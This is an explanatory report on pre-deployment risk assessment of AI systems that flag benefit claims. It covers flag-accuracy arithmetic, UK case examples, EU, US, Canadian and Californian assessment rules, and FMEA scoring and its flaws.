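# Risk assessment of AI systems before deployment: who performs it, which failure modes it names, and what it proves about individual decisions

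## What a pre-deployment risk assessment is, and how it differs from an assessment of one case

A pre-deployment risk assessment of an AI system is a written analysis, completed before anyone uses the system, of how it could cause harm and what the people responsible for it will do about that. Public agencies and hospitals use AI systems to sort people, for instance to choose whose benefit claim to check or which patient to see first, and an assessment of such a system covers everyone it will sort. Someone who disputes a decision has a narrower question, whether the system was right about them, and an assessment of the whole system cannot settle it. The assessment may still help, depending on who wrote it, what they included and whether anyone kept it.

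### One example and its vocabulary

A fictional benefits agency pays housing support on 100,000 claims and buys a scoring system from a software company. The system compares each claim with wage and tenancy records and estimates how likely the claim is to contain an error. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags the claim for a caseworker to review. In November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry, was testing a similar system, an AI model that selects which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to review. Staff will make all the decisions, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

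The software company is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The European Union's AI Act uses both terms in roughly these senses. One organization can be both. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of a machine-learning model that screens requests for advance payments, lists no outside supplier.

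A failure mode is a specific way the system, or part of it, can go wrong. In the agency's system, the record-matching step could assign a claimant the wages of another person with the same name and date of birth. Harm is what people suffer as a result. In this example, the agency might cut the claimant's payment, causing the claimant to fall behind on rent.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, whether or not any part has failed. In the glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a hazard leads to a loss only together with particular conditions in the system's surroundings. Suppose the agency stops payment on every flagged claim until a caseworker clears it, and then half the caseworkers leave. The software matches every record correctly and meets its specification, but people with valid claims go months without rent money. A safety engineer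 asks whether a system meets its intent and also what harm the intent itself could do. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) criticizes AI developers for too easily treating a system that meets its intent as safe.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The same definition appears in ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product-safety standards are based, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) prefer to describe risk in terms of the severity of the consequences and the uncertainty about them, because a single probability can hide how little the assessor knows. An assessor with weak evidence might do better to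 put the chance of an error between 25% and 50% than at 40%.

Safeguards reduce risk without removing it. The agency might keep paying during a review and require a third identifier before it links two records. Some wrong matches would still get through, and some caseworkers would believe them. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and somebody at the agency has to accept it.

### Where the practice came from

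The practice comes partly from safety engineering, which took shape around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part or step can fail and rank the failures. They have used it on the space shuttle and in American nuclear plants. In a newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for unsafe control actions and the conditions that lead to them. Arguments in the 1970s about nuclear power, smoking and food safety prompted a general science of risk, which Wilson and colleagues date to the 1980s.

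The rest comes from public administration. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major project in writing before going ahead. Privacy regulators later adapted the idea to databases, and the US E-Government Act of 2002 required privacy impact assessments for many federal systems. An impact assessment starts from the people a project affects and their rights, whereas an engineer would start from the parts.

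Khlaaf reserves "risk assessment" for a systematic method that identifies, evaluates and reports a system's risks. That method is one component of risk management, which is a continuous process across a whole organisation. People often confuse risk management with both kinds of assessment.

### The general assessment and the single case

Engineers and impact assessors both produce general assessments, which cover all the cases a system will handle. They estimate how often the system will go wrong, for whom and how badly, and judge whether that is acceptable. The assessor may examine the model alone, the system around it, or the agency's policy of using it. The software company can test its model on old claims before selling it. Only the agency knows how many caseworkers it has and whether a flag will lead to a letter or a stopped payment, so the agency has to assess the policy.

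A model's good test score does not guarantee that it will work well in use. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning tool. Its reported score was above 0.80 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of the hospital patients with sepsis. It also raised too many false alarms, and staff came to distrust it.

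A case-specific assessment examines whether anyone should rely on the system's output for one person or one event. For example, a caseworker or an appeal tribunal can check whether a particular claim is really wrong, using the wage records attached to it and often papers that only the claimant holds. Nobody can do this before deployment, because there is no output yet to examine.

The Department for Work and Pensions partly separates the two kinds of assessment. It says that caseworkers receive referrals from its advances model mixed with a control group, and that they see no risk score and do not know which referrals came from the model. They decide on the evidence in the claim, and claimants can appeal in the usual way.

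The two assessments can also reach opposite conclusions. DWP uses a non-AI tool to pick out Housing Benefit claims for checking. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that in 2021–22 full case reviews of the claims it picked saved £2.71 for every pound they cost. Only 34% of those claims turned out to be wrong that year. A finance director could reasonably call the policy a success even though about two in three of the people under review were receiving the right amount.

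### The arithmetic of flags

Of the fictional agency's 100,000 claims, for example, 1,000 (1%) are wrong. The system flags 800 of these (80%) and 1,980 of the 99,000 correct claims (2%), so about 29% of its flags are right.

Suppose 10,000 of these claimants work for several employers at once. Their claims are wrong 1% of the time, the same rate as everyone else's, but their wage records are messier, so the system wrongly flags 6% of their correct claims. Only about 12% of the flags in this group are right, compared with 34% among the other 90,000 claimants, so the agency's overall figure of 29% is accurate for neither group.

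| | All claims | Several employers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Wrong claims | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Flags on wrong claims | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| Flags on correct claims | 1,980 | 594 | 1,386 |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 12% | 34% |

Two quantities fix the last row. One is the base rate π, the share of claims that are wrong. The other is the likelihood ratio LR, which is how many times more often the system flags a wrong claim than a correct one. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a study of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, gives the formula:

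share of flags that are right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR))

This is Bayes' theorem rearranged, and it holds for any method of flagging, including human judgment. The agency flags 80% of wrong claims and 2% of correct ones, so its ratio is 40. For people with several employers, the ratio is about 13. At a 1% base rate, the ratio must reach 99 for half the flags to be right. The agency would have to cut its false-flag rate from 2% to about 0.8% while still catching as many wrong claims. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores would not achieve this, because it leaves the claims in the same order.

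The base rate matters just as much, and it varies widely between benefits. The *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, puts overpayments in 2025–26 at 8.5% of spending on Universal Credit and 0.2% of spending on the State Pension. These are shares of money, not of claims, so the comparison is rough. But if the same shares of claims were wrong, the agency's system, unchanged, would be right in 79% of its flags on Universal Credit and 7% on the State Pension.

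The share of errors that a system catches and the share of its flags that are right are also easy to confuse, and both are often called accuracy. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food benefits, assumes that 80% of flags correspond to real errors. In the fictional agency's assessment, 80% is instead the share of errors that the system catches. For 80% of its flags to be right as well, the system could raise only 200 false flags, about a tenth of its current number.

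Real systems show the same unevenness between groups. In July 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions published *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a general assessment of a model that was already in use. The model flagged applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, and the flags on the older group were 0.58 times as likely to be right. In the fictional agency, people with several employers attract flags 2.9 times as often as everyone else, and those flags are about a third as likely to be right. The department decided to keep its model running and retrain it. Its measure of a correct flag is weak because it counts a flag as right when a caseworker refuses the payment, even if the refusal was a mistake.

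### What a sound assessment leaves open, and what it adds

Even if every number in the agency's assessment were exact, it would not identify which 800 of the 2,780 flagged claims are wrong. The 29% is the error rate across all flagged claims. A caseworker who learns that the claimant has several employers should lower the estimate to 12%, and one who then sees that the payslips match the claim should drop the suspicion. A claim without a flag can also be wrong, as are 200 of the 97,220 that the system let through.

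A higher figure would not change the principle, although it might change what the agency can fairly do. If 95% of flags were right, a letter asking every flagged claimant for documents would seem fair. Stopping their payments without examining each case would still wrongly punish one in twenty of them. Courts differ on how far they accept group statistics as proof about one person. Human checks have limits too, and the food-benefit simulation accounts for reviewers who fail to confirm an error that the AI has correctly flagged.

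The general assessment does supply a starting probability that a flag is correct. A caseworker who knows that seven flags in ten are mistaken will read the file differently from one who treats a flag as near-proof. But the probability must come from conditions similar to those in which the tool is used. According to The Guardian, DWP rolled out its Housing Benefit tool after a pilot in which 64% of the flagged claims were wrong, but over the next three years the yearly figure was between 34% and 37%. A caseworker who relied on the pilot would have thought a flagged claim nearly twice as likely to be wrong as it was.

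An assessment can also record known weak spots and the conditions under which its results hold, because it doesn't show how the system will behave outside those conditions. Khlaaf borrows a term for them from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the specific conditions in which a system is supposed to behave properly.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, changed how it checked individual cases without formally assessing the risk. It was matching Child Benefit claims against travel records to find parents who had moved abroad. This data matching was not described as AI, but the distinction between assessing a system and assessing one case still applies. In the 2024 pilot, staff first checked payroll records for signs of a job in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone contacted the claimant. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC moved this check to the end of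 the process because it had only temporary staff, who would have found it too complicated. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) estimates that the share of investigated matches in which the claimant proved ineligible fell from 54% to 38%.

The drop does not isolate the effect of the payroll check, because the rollout also searched five years of travel instead of one, and HMRC itself credits a later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. Still, the pilot's 54% plainly did not apply to a claimant whom HMRC contacted in the rollout. A written condition ("valid only after the payroll check") would have given that claimant something to cite. So would a note on weaknesses, such as the fact that people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border looked as if they had never returned.

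HMRC foresaw in its impact assessment that eligible families would have their payments suspended, but it evidently misjudged how severe the harm would be. It described the consequence as a small administrative burden. Travellers to most of Europe then received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

### Who assesses, what they name and what persists

What an assessment can tell a person disputing a decision depends first on who performs it. The provider knows the model and the deployer knows how it is used, but both have reasons to find the system acceptable. Outside assessors have less to protect but must rely on what they are shown. The IMA, which monitors EU citizens' rights in Britain, looked into DWP's advances model and took no further action, as its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records. Classified information had satisfied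 it that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can treat groups differently without using group membership as an input. DWP's own figures show that the model flags non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, though the flags are about equally likely to be right for both groups.

How useful a risk assessment is in a single case also depends on how specifically it describes the risks. If a claimant's file contains another person's wages, an assessment that lists "data quality" as a risk is little help, but the caseworker would know where to look if it listed false matches between people with the same name and birth date.

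Reviewing a disputed flag requires the assessment as it stood at the time and a way to match it to the version of the system that produced the flag. The public record of the advances model omits the model's version, architecture and description of its training data, under an exemption in freedom of information law. DWP may well hold all of this. But it had also announced that it would retrain the model, and an applicant could not tell from that record whether the published error figures described the version that flagged them.

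## Legal texts on who must assess an AI system and which risks they must name

How much an assessment tells an outsider depends a good deal on what the law required of the people who wrote it. The European Union's AI Act, a White House memo to US federal agencies, a Canadian government directive, and California's privacy regulations all set such requirements. All four leave the writing to the organization that wants to sell or use the system, and none requires it to list failure modes.

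### The provider's duty in the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding on public benefits, scoring credit and screening job applicants. They also include certain products, such as medical devices, and the AI components that keep them safe. The fictional agency's tool for scoring benefit claims very probably falls under Annex III.

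The European Commission's official copy of *Article 9* requires providers to maintain a documented process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system is used as intended. It must also estimate the risks that may emerge under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against the identified risks. After release, it must evaluate any further risks that its monitoring reveals.

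In the European Commission's *Recital 65*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, misuse includes uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from "readily predictable human behaviour". A busy caseworker who stops a payment because of a flag, without opening the file, would surely count. The provider should describe such uses in the instructions for use, so that the agency knows about them before it starts using the system.

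The provider must also test the system before release, against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. This prevents it from finding a false-flag rate of 6% and only then deciding that 6% is acceptable. But Article 9 sets no figure, so the provider could choose a threshold of 6% or 10% if it can defend that as appropriate to the system's purpose.

Article 9 covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. This limit matters a lot for benefit claimants because a shortage of caseworkers can leave their payments frozen, and the software company can do little about that beyond warning that flags need prompt review.

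Someone must also judge that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable, but Article 9 does not specify who. For most Annex III systems, it will be somebody at the provider. Among the Annex III uses, independent certifiers currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as face recognition, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

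### The deployer's duty in the AI Act

Some deployers have a separate duty to assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it. According to *Article 27*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the provision, this duty applies to most Annex III systems when the deployer is a public body or a private company that provides public services. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI is also exempt, unless it provides a public service.

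The assessment has six elements:

1. the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose;
2. how long and how often the deployer will use it;
3. the categories of people and groups whom it is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
5. how human oversight will work;
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its complaint mechanisms.

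The fourth element is the most useful to a claimant because it ties harms to particular groups. Suppose the software company has disclosed that its system wrongly flags 6% of correct claims from people with several employers. The agency would then have to take this error rate into account. If the company never measured the rate, Article 27 does not require the agency to run its own test.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. A small town could then avoid repeating work that a larger one has done well, but its assessment could also end up describing the other town's staffing and procedures instead of its own.

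After that, the deployer must update the assessment if it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed, so the duty depends on the deployer's own opinion. If this rule had applied to HMRC, moving the payroll check in its Child Benefit matching would have changed the first element, the description of the process. But an official who saw the change as a minor reorganisation might not have updated the assessment.

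The deployer must send its results, on a standard form, to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems. It can skip this step if the regulator has allowed the system onto the market under an emergency exception. Article 27 contains no approval step, so the deployer does not have to wait for an answer.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

European data protection law already requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data. The original Article 27 said that the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" that assessment. Under the new wording, a deployer may cross-refer to the data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already meets one of the obligations. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomes the decision to keep the rights assessment but warns that the cross-references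 could narrow it to data protection risks.

The wording gives some protection against this. A deployer cannot meet the obligation to describe complaint mechanisms by citing a data protection assessment that never mentions them. It is harder to predict whether a regulator will notice the omission in a form full of cross-references. Smaller providers can use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

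The larger change is a delay, so neither Article 9 nor Article 27 applies yet. The European Union moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring product before the relevant date, it can also keep selling that product afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

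### The memo to US federal agencies

The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21, directs US agencies to adopt AI faster while managing the risks of its more serious uses. It replaced a memo from the Biden administration and does not cover AI in national security systems. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow its minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. An agency that does not follow them must stop using the AI unless it has a waiver.

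AI is high-impact when an agency relies on what it produces as "a principal basis" for deciding or doing something that legally binds people or materially affects their rights or safety. The memo lists many uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including fraud detection in government services and decisions on continued eligibility for benefits. An official can rebut the presumption in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, a post that every agency must fill.

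An official at a benefits agency, for example, could argue that a system that flags cases is not high-impact because a flag only tells caseworkers which file to open, and their decision rests on the wage records inside. That argument is reasonable if payments continue during the review, but weak if the agency stops them as soon as the flag appears. Human review does not by itself rule out a high-impact finding, since the memo allows for one with or without human oversight.

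Before deployment, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice, and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. Agencies often buy systems whose code and data they cannot inspect, but they can still query the system and study its outputs, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. These tests can measure how often the fictional agency's tool flags correct claims, but they may not reveal that the cause is a faulty match between two people's wage records.

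The agency must also complete an impact assessment, which has to cover:

- the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit compared with existing processes;
- the quality of the data and its fitness for that purpose, including any information in it about groups that discrimination law protects;
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties of using the AI and of not using it, with measures against the bad ones;
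- a schedule for reassessment, and procedures for reassessing after a significant modification;
- costs and expected savings;
- the results of an independent review;
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

The independent reviewer works inside the agency but must not have taken part in the system's development. The reviewer's comments must go to the official who accepts the risk, and they become part of the assessment. The Executive Office of the President wants agency heads to be able to delegate risk acceptance so that decisions can move quickly. A claimant may at least find that a particular official accepted the residual risk. Article 9 of the AI Act does not guarantee this.

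A Chief AI Officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a specific system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to the White House budget office within 30 days. The agency publishes a summary as far as the law permits.

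An agency can pilot high-impact AI without the minimum practices if the trial is small and short and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency should still let people opt in or out when possible and follow the practices where practicable. The reason for the exemption is that agencies use pilots to learn what an assessment ought to contain. But a claimant whose payment stops during a pilot has the same trouble paying rent as one whose payment stops later.

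The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that layered AI guidance and purchasing rules made it difficult for agencies and vendors to tell when during a purchase to assess the risks. An agency that assesses a product after signing the contract has less power to demand changes or test data.

### Canada's questionnaire

In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, much of which is arithmetic. The Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of a programme, a senior civil servant, is responsible for completing and publishing the assessment before the system goes into use. The directive can cover simple rule-based software as well as AI, if the system makes or supports a decision about a client's rights or interests and replaces or assists human judgment, even if it only flags claims to be sent to a caseworker.

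The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to pilots whose outputs affect real clients, which is stricter than the American approach. The directive has wide exclusions elsewhere. It does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, the national tax authority, so it might not cover a system like HMRC's data matching if that agency ran it.

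According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data, and are worth up to 169 points. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it takes 15% off its risk score. It then divides the risk score by 169 to find the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that.

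Because of that cut-off, a single mitigation point can change a project's level. Suppose a project scores 90 points for risk, which is 53% and puts it at Level III. With 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%, it gets no deduction. With 62 points, or just over 80%, its risk score falls to 76.5, which is 45% and puts it at Level II.

Under the directive's 2023 text, this one point would remove the requirements that a human make the final decision and that the department's most senior official give approval. Level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government amended the directive in June 2025, so some details may have changed. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior accountability and better testing among the amendment's aims.

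Departments that don't know the answer to a question must pick the option with the lowest score, which can make a system look safer. A project with 51 points (30%) is at Level II. If the department cannot answer data questions worth 10 of those points, and the lowest option for each is zero, the project falls to 41 points (24%) and lands in Level I. An outside expert must check the answers from Level II upwards but not at Level I, so the rule can exempt a project from review when the department's lack of knowledge is a reason to ask more questions.

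The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before launch to confirm that the answers describe the system it built. It publishes the second version on a government website. It must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The scope guide's examples of a change include using the system on a new population of clients and upgrading its analytical capabilities. Retraining the model does not count if its capabilities stay much the same. But a retrained model with the same capabilities can make mistakes about different people, so published error figures may be out of date after retraining, as they may be for Britain's model for advance payments.

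### California's privacy risk assessment

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, apply directly to private companies, unlike the American memo and the Canadian directive. The regulations require businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law to assess certain uses of personal information before starting them. A bank or a large landlord may be covered, but a public benefits agency is not.

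A business must do a risk assessment if it sells or shares personal information, or processes sensitive information such as health data. It must also do one if it uses automated technology to replace, or nearly replace, human decision-making in a "significant decision" about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. The same duty applies to a business that trains such technology on personal information or draws automated conclusions about workers or students from systematic observation.

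The business must state its purpose specifically, and "to improve our services" is not specific enough. It must describe the information it will use, the benefits it expects, the negative impacts on privacy, and its safeguards. The privacy impacts it may consider include discrimination, economic loss and psychological harm. For automated decisions, it must also explain the logic of the technology, with any assumptions or limitations, and how it will use the output.

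Employees who will handle the information must take part in the assessment, and the business may bring in outside experts. The report names the people who supplied information for it and those who reviewed or approved it, except for lawyers giving legal advice. At least one approver must have the authority to help decide whether the processing goes ahead. Listing these names is more useful than a signature alone, because someone who later asks why a risk is missing can see who took part.

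The business must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, such as one that creates a new negative impact or weakens a safeguard. For uses that began before 2026 and continue, it has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

| | Who writes it | Who approves it | What they must name | What triggers a new or updated assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
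| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider | Nobody specified; outside certifiers for some systems | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights | Regular review; findings from monitoring |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Nobody outside; the regulator receives notice | Affected groups, specific risks of harm, oversight, response | The deployer considers that an element has changed |
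| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agency | The official who accepts the risk, after internal review | Purpose, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights | A schedule; significant modification |
| Canada's directive | Federal department | Senior officials; ministers at Level IV (2023 text) | Answers on risk and mitigation | A schedule; a change in functions or scope |
| California's regulations | Business, with staff who handle the data | A person with a say in whether to proceed | Negative impacts on privacy, with their sources and causes | Three years; a material change |

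### Categories of harm and failure modes

The amended AI Act mentions "failure modes" in Article 25, which concerns companies that take over someone else's system. A firm that adapts a general office tool to score benefit claims, for example, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The European Union now requires the original provider to tell that firm about "known limitations and failure modes" where relevant. The original provider has to share only what it already knows and does not have to search for more. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

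Other provisions come close to requiring assessors to name failure modes. Article 9 requires a judgment of the residual risk from "each hazard", which calls for a list of hazards, and a competent engineer would probably use that list to identify the failures behind them. Annex IV of the Act requires technical documentation to cover foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk. The American memo lists ways in which risks can arise, such as inaccurate outputs and deliberate attempts to fool the system, but only as guidance on understanding risk. California's requirement to state the "sources and causes" of negative impacts is perhaps the closest, though a business could still answer it with "inaccurate data".

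The fictional agency could write in its assessment, "Poor data quality may lead to wrongful interruption of payments. Staff will review all flags." This names a risk, a harm and a safeguard, and with a line about the groups at risk it might satisfy any of the three regimes for public bodies. The agency would do better to name the false match between people who share a name and birth date, warn that it shows up as wages from an unfamiliar employer, and tell staff to check a third identifier.

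An outsider can check the better version by asking whether the agency ever added the third identifier. The vague version can't be tested this way, because almost any mistake the system makes will involve "data quality" and the agency can claim to have foreseen it.

Published answers can be this vague. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model that helps manage work on Employment Insurance claims. When asked how it would keep the system confined to the clients' needs, the department replied that it would follow the Treasury Board's rules and approval process. It also described random manual checks of claims where no change in benefit was anticipated. These checks are a sensible safeguard, presumably meant to catch claims that the model wrongly passes over, but the department's answer doesn't describe that failure or what might cause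 it.

Still, legislators have decent reasons to write laws around harms. A law that required only a list of failure modes might miss a hazard like the shortage of caseworkers, in which no part of the software fails, whereas answering Article 27's questions about affected groups and human oversight should reveal it. One statute also has to cover face recognition, credit scores and medical devices, which fail in very different ways. Legislators can reasonably leave the details to technical standards, although in Europe delays to those standards are one reason the duties themselves are late.

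But a law could ask for both by requiring, for each serious harm, at least one account of how the system or the people around it could cause that harm. This would add some work for every agency, and more for those that had not already considered how such harms could happen.

### Self-assessment and independent review

Self-assessment has advantages. The people who build or run a system know things that an outsider will take weeks to learn, and they can assess it early, while it is still easy to change. Canada's first questionnaire comes at the start of the design phase because its results determine what the department must do next. Peer review also takes time. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months, and reviewers may need security clearance.

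The assessor usually wants the system to go ahead. HMRC's description of suspended payments as a small administrative burden does not prove bad faith, since an official who has spent months on a project can sincerely underestimate its effect on a family that receives a 14-page letter. An outsider, or better still someone who has claimed the benefit, would be less likely to make that mistake.

Canada goes furthest towards outside review. Projects from Level II up need review by at least one expert, and Level IV projects need at least two, with separate reports. The reviewer first checks the department's answers against the evidence to confirm the impact level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier draft of the 2025 amendment, proposed adding this check to the directive itself.

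Canadian reviewers are not fully independent. The department chooses them and supplies their documents. It may also pay them, which the guide identifies as a possible conflict of interest. They assess the evidence "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so they may never run the model. The American reviewer has easier access to the system but works for the same employer as the official who accepts the risk.

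Neither reviewer can stop a launch. In the United States the comments go to the official who signs. In Canada the report goes to the Assistant Deputy Minister, who considers it, and the department can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. A written objection still has some value in a later dispute. If a reviewer warned that nobody had tested the record matching on people with the same name, the agency could hardly say afterwards that the problem was unforeseeable. The Canadian report should also state the date of the review and the version of the model, which would help a claimant check whether the report describes the system that flagged them.

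Independent review would do more good earlier, when an organization decides whether the strict rules apply to it. A European provider can conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, unless the system profiles individuals. An American official can find that an AI output is not a principal basis for a decision. A Canadian department's own answers can place its system in Level I. In each case, the people who would have to do the extra work decide whether it is necessary, without needing an independent reviewer to agree first.

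Disclosure rules provide a partial check on organisations that classify their own systems. In the EU, a provider must document its reasoning and register the system in a public database. US agencies must publish summaries of their determinations as far as the law permits, and Canadian departments publish their assessment answers even at Level I, the lowest impact level. California does not require a business to file anything if it decides its software falls outside the rules.

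## Two engineering methods for identifying failure modes

The law mostly leaves assessors to work out how a system could fail. Engineers have two methods for this. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system, while system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm. The fictional benefits agency could use either method on its scoring system, but the two resulting lists of failure modes would only partly overlap.

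### FMEA step by step

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to software that generates images from text. In their version of FMEA, analysts:

1. list the functions of a system, or the steps of a process;
2. identify the failure modes of each one;
3. describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10;
4. identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur from 1 to 10;
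5. identify the existing checks and score detection from 1 (they will very probably catch the failure) to 10 (they will very probably miss it);
6. multiply the three scores into a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

A high score on the detection scale means that a failure is hard to detect, so the scale is easy to read backwards. An earlier paper by Rismani and colleagues reverses it. An analyst who followed that paper would put the failures that are hardest to detect at the bottom of the list.

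The second step takes some imagination, so analysts prompt themselves by asking whether a function could fail completely, work only in part, do too much, or do something nobody intended. Rismani and colleagues studied an image model whose data preparation included filtering out non-English text. They realised that the filter might also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use, and so make the software less useful to artists from those groups. Across six steps of data preparation, they found 22 failure modes, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences. They did not need detailed information about the model, so the method may also help an agency that has bought a model it cannot inspect.

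The benefits agency could apply the same prompts to its record-matching step. The software might find none of a claimant's wage records, find only some, attach too many, or attach somebody else's. In health care, according to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, people from several disciplines do the analysis together and draw a flowchart of the process before they score anything. The agency would want its team to include the software company's engineer, a caseworker, and someone who handles appeals.

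Their table might look like this, with illustrative scores for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), and the risk priority number (RPN) in the last column.

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing check | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import wage records | The records are out of date | The system flags a claimant over a job that has ended | Employers report late | Caseworker checks the date of the last payslip | 5 | 7 | 4 | 140 |
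| Match records to claims | The system attaches another person's wages | The agency cuts a valid payment and the claimant may lose their home | Two people share a name and birth date | Caseworker may notice an unfamiliar employer | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Score the claim | The population has shifted since training | False flags rise among people with several employers | More people now combine part-time jobs | Yearly accuracy review | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |
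| Review the flag | Staff accept every flag | Wrong flags turn into wrong decisions | Heavy workload, too much trust in the score | Managers sample a few files | 8 | 5 | 7 | 280 |
| Write to the claimant | The same letter goes out twice | Confusion and extra phone calls | The mailing job restarts after an error | Complaints from claimants | 3 | 5 | 6 | 90 |

### The trouble with multiplying the scores

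The agency would start with the staff who accept every flag, which seems sensible. But the false match ties for last place with the duplicate letter, because 9 × 2 × 5 and 3 × 5 × 6 both equal 90, even though a false match could lead to somebody losing their home and a duplicate letter only wastes postage. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores, 21 give 90.

The statistician Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that the scores are ranks, so multiplying them is not justified. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has established that it is three times as bad. The 1,000 combinations of scores also produce only 120 different products, and as many as 24 combinations share a single product. In his example from the car industry, two faults each affect about one vehicle in three and tie at 360. One is a dangerous fault that the maker has a fair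 chance of catching at the design stage, and the other is a flaw in fit and finish that it cannot catch.

Wheeler would put the three digits side by side, with severity first. The agency's failures then get the codes 925 (the false match), 857 (staff who accept every flag), 658 (the population shift), 574 (old records) and 356 (the duplicate letter). The false match moves from joint last to first.

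A reader of Wheeler's column fairly objected that this ranks 811 above 799. A failure that almost never happens, and that the checks nearly always catch, comes ahead of one that is slightly less severe but common and very hard to detect. Wheeler prefers five levels to ten, which makes such comparisons coarser but does not eliminate them.

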